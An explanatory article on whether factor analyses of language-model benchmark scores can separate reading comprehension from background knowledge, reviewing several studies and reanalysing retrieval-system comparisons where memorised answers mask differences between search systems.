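Psychologists use factor analysis to find out whether tests measure different abilities. They look for groups of tests on which the same people do well, and explain each group by an underlying ability, called a factor. If reading and knowledge were separate abilities in language models, scores on reading tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on knowledge tests.

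Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They expected four separate abilities, including reading and knowledge, but that analysis produced negative variances, which are impossible. The version that fitted acceptably had one general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variation, and a smaller factor that combined reading with knowledge.

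Scores on the two reading tests with history passages correlated at 0.94 to 0.96 with scores on the knowledge tests, but at only 0.86 and 0.89 with scores on the third reading test, WinoGrande. At a correlation of 0.95, knowledge scores predict about 90% of the variation in reading scores (0.95²). Given the tests' reliability, about a third of the remaining 10% is measurement error. A reading score adjusted for knowledge would rely on the small part left over.

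These correlations don't prove that reading and knowledge are the same ability. The history and knowledge tests all came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, so they shared a format. Models may also have answered some of the history questions from memory, which Ilić and Gignac couldn't check because they had no scores for the questions without their passages. Bigger and better-trained models also tend to be better at most things, so their scores would rise together even if the abilities were distinct, as height and vocabulary do among children of different ages.

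An earlier analysis also failed to separate reading from background knowledge. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 language models and found a factor they called comprehension. It was about as closely tied to WikiFact, a test of factual recall, as to NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts. The statistical model fitted the data poorly, as the researchers expected with so few language models.

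Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, tries to account for the effect of size. Its "structured capabilities model" has two parts:

ability = effect of size × log(number of weights) + remainder

transformed test score = sum of (loading × ability) + error specific to the test

A loading is a measure of how strongly a test depends on an ability. The transformation lets scores follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the chance level, rises with ability and flattens near 100%. Ordinary factor analysis uses a straight line and has no term for size.

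Kearns fitted the model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation explained by all the factors. The new model produced three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. They correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, intuition about meaning, and keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for the language models' size.

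The thesis's results only partly support that conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size also found three main factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. All three new factors still correlate with size. Including size improved the balance between fit and complexity. The full model also had a lower average error than a rival method when predicting scores on tasks left out of the fitting (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). One of the 19 tasks accounts for about 70% of the difference.

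The structured capabilities model doesn't separate knowledge from reading. None of its factors matches either ability, and the data include no comparison of scores with and without passages. The model might separate them better if it used several reading tests about invented worlds, where only the passage helps, and several knowledge tests with no passage. Even then, the researcher would need to specify the two abilities in advance and check whether the data fit, whereas Kearns derived the factors from the data.

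Separate scores can be useful even when abilities are closely related. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 open models and estimated that ability in science and mathematics correlates at 0.965 with ability in other subjects. Yet choosing the top 50 models by overall score would miss 11 of the top 50 for science and mathematics. Some of those 11 may have missed the cut by chance, but someone who needs a model for scientific work should still look at the separate score.

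### How memory affects comparisons of search systems

Background knowledge can also hide differences between search systems that supply documents to the same language model. If the model can answer half of the questions without the documents, those answers count toward even a poor search system's score.

Liu and colleagues compared four search systems on original benchmark questions and on the SeedRG versions with new names. HippoRAG and GraphRAG organise documents as networks of linked facts. OGRAG relies on categories defined by experts, and SemanticRAG simply looks for text whose meaning is similar to the question's. With GPT-5 answering the HotpotQA questions, the results were:

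| Search system | Original questions (%) | New questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | 86.5 | 47.3 |
| SemanticRAG | 83.8 | 44.6 |
| GraphRAG | 85.1 | 36.5 |
| OGRAG | 85.1 | 29.7 |

The gap between the best and worst systems grew from 2.7 points to 17.6, or from 2 of the 74 questions to 13. Liu and colleagues conclude that the old benchmarks concealed real differences, but the gap did not grow everywhere:

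| Model answering | HotpotQA, original (points) | HotpotQA, new (points) | 2WikiMultihopQA, original (points) | 2WikiMultihopQA, new (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 18.6 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 14.3 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, the original questions separated the systems more clearly than the new ones did, whichever model answered. HippoRAG also led GraphRAG and OGRAG on the original questions of these two benchmarks with every model, although Liu and colleagues present that lead as visible only on the new questions. When Claude answered the new HotpotQA questions, HippoRAG only tied with GraphRAG.

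Memory can't fully explain GPT-5's results on HotpotQA either. If GPT-5 knew half of the original answers, the choice of search system could affect only the other half, so the 17.6-point gap on the new questions should have shrunk to about 9 points on the original ones, not 2.7. With 74 questions, chance could account for much of the difference. The 17.6-point gap has a margin of error of about ±15 points if the two runs are treated as independent. GPT-5 even answered three more of the new questions correctly with HippoRAG's documents than with the correct ones. The results on 2WikiMultihopQA are better evidence of real differences, because Liu and colleagues generated new questions four times and the best and worst systems stayed the same.

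A tester may not need new questions for this comparison. All four search systems supply documents to the same language model, so the questions it can't answer without documents are the same for each system. For GPT-5, that would be about 37 of the 74 original HotpotQA questions. This is too few for a firm ranking, but the full benchmark would provide many more.
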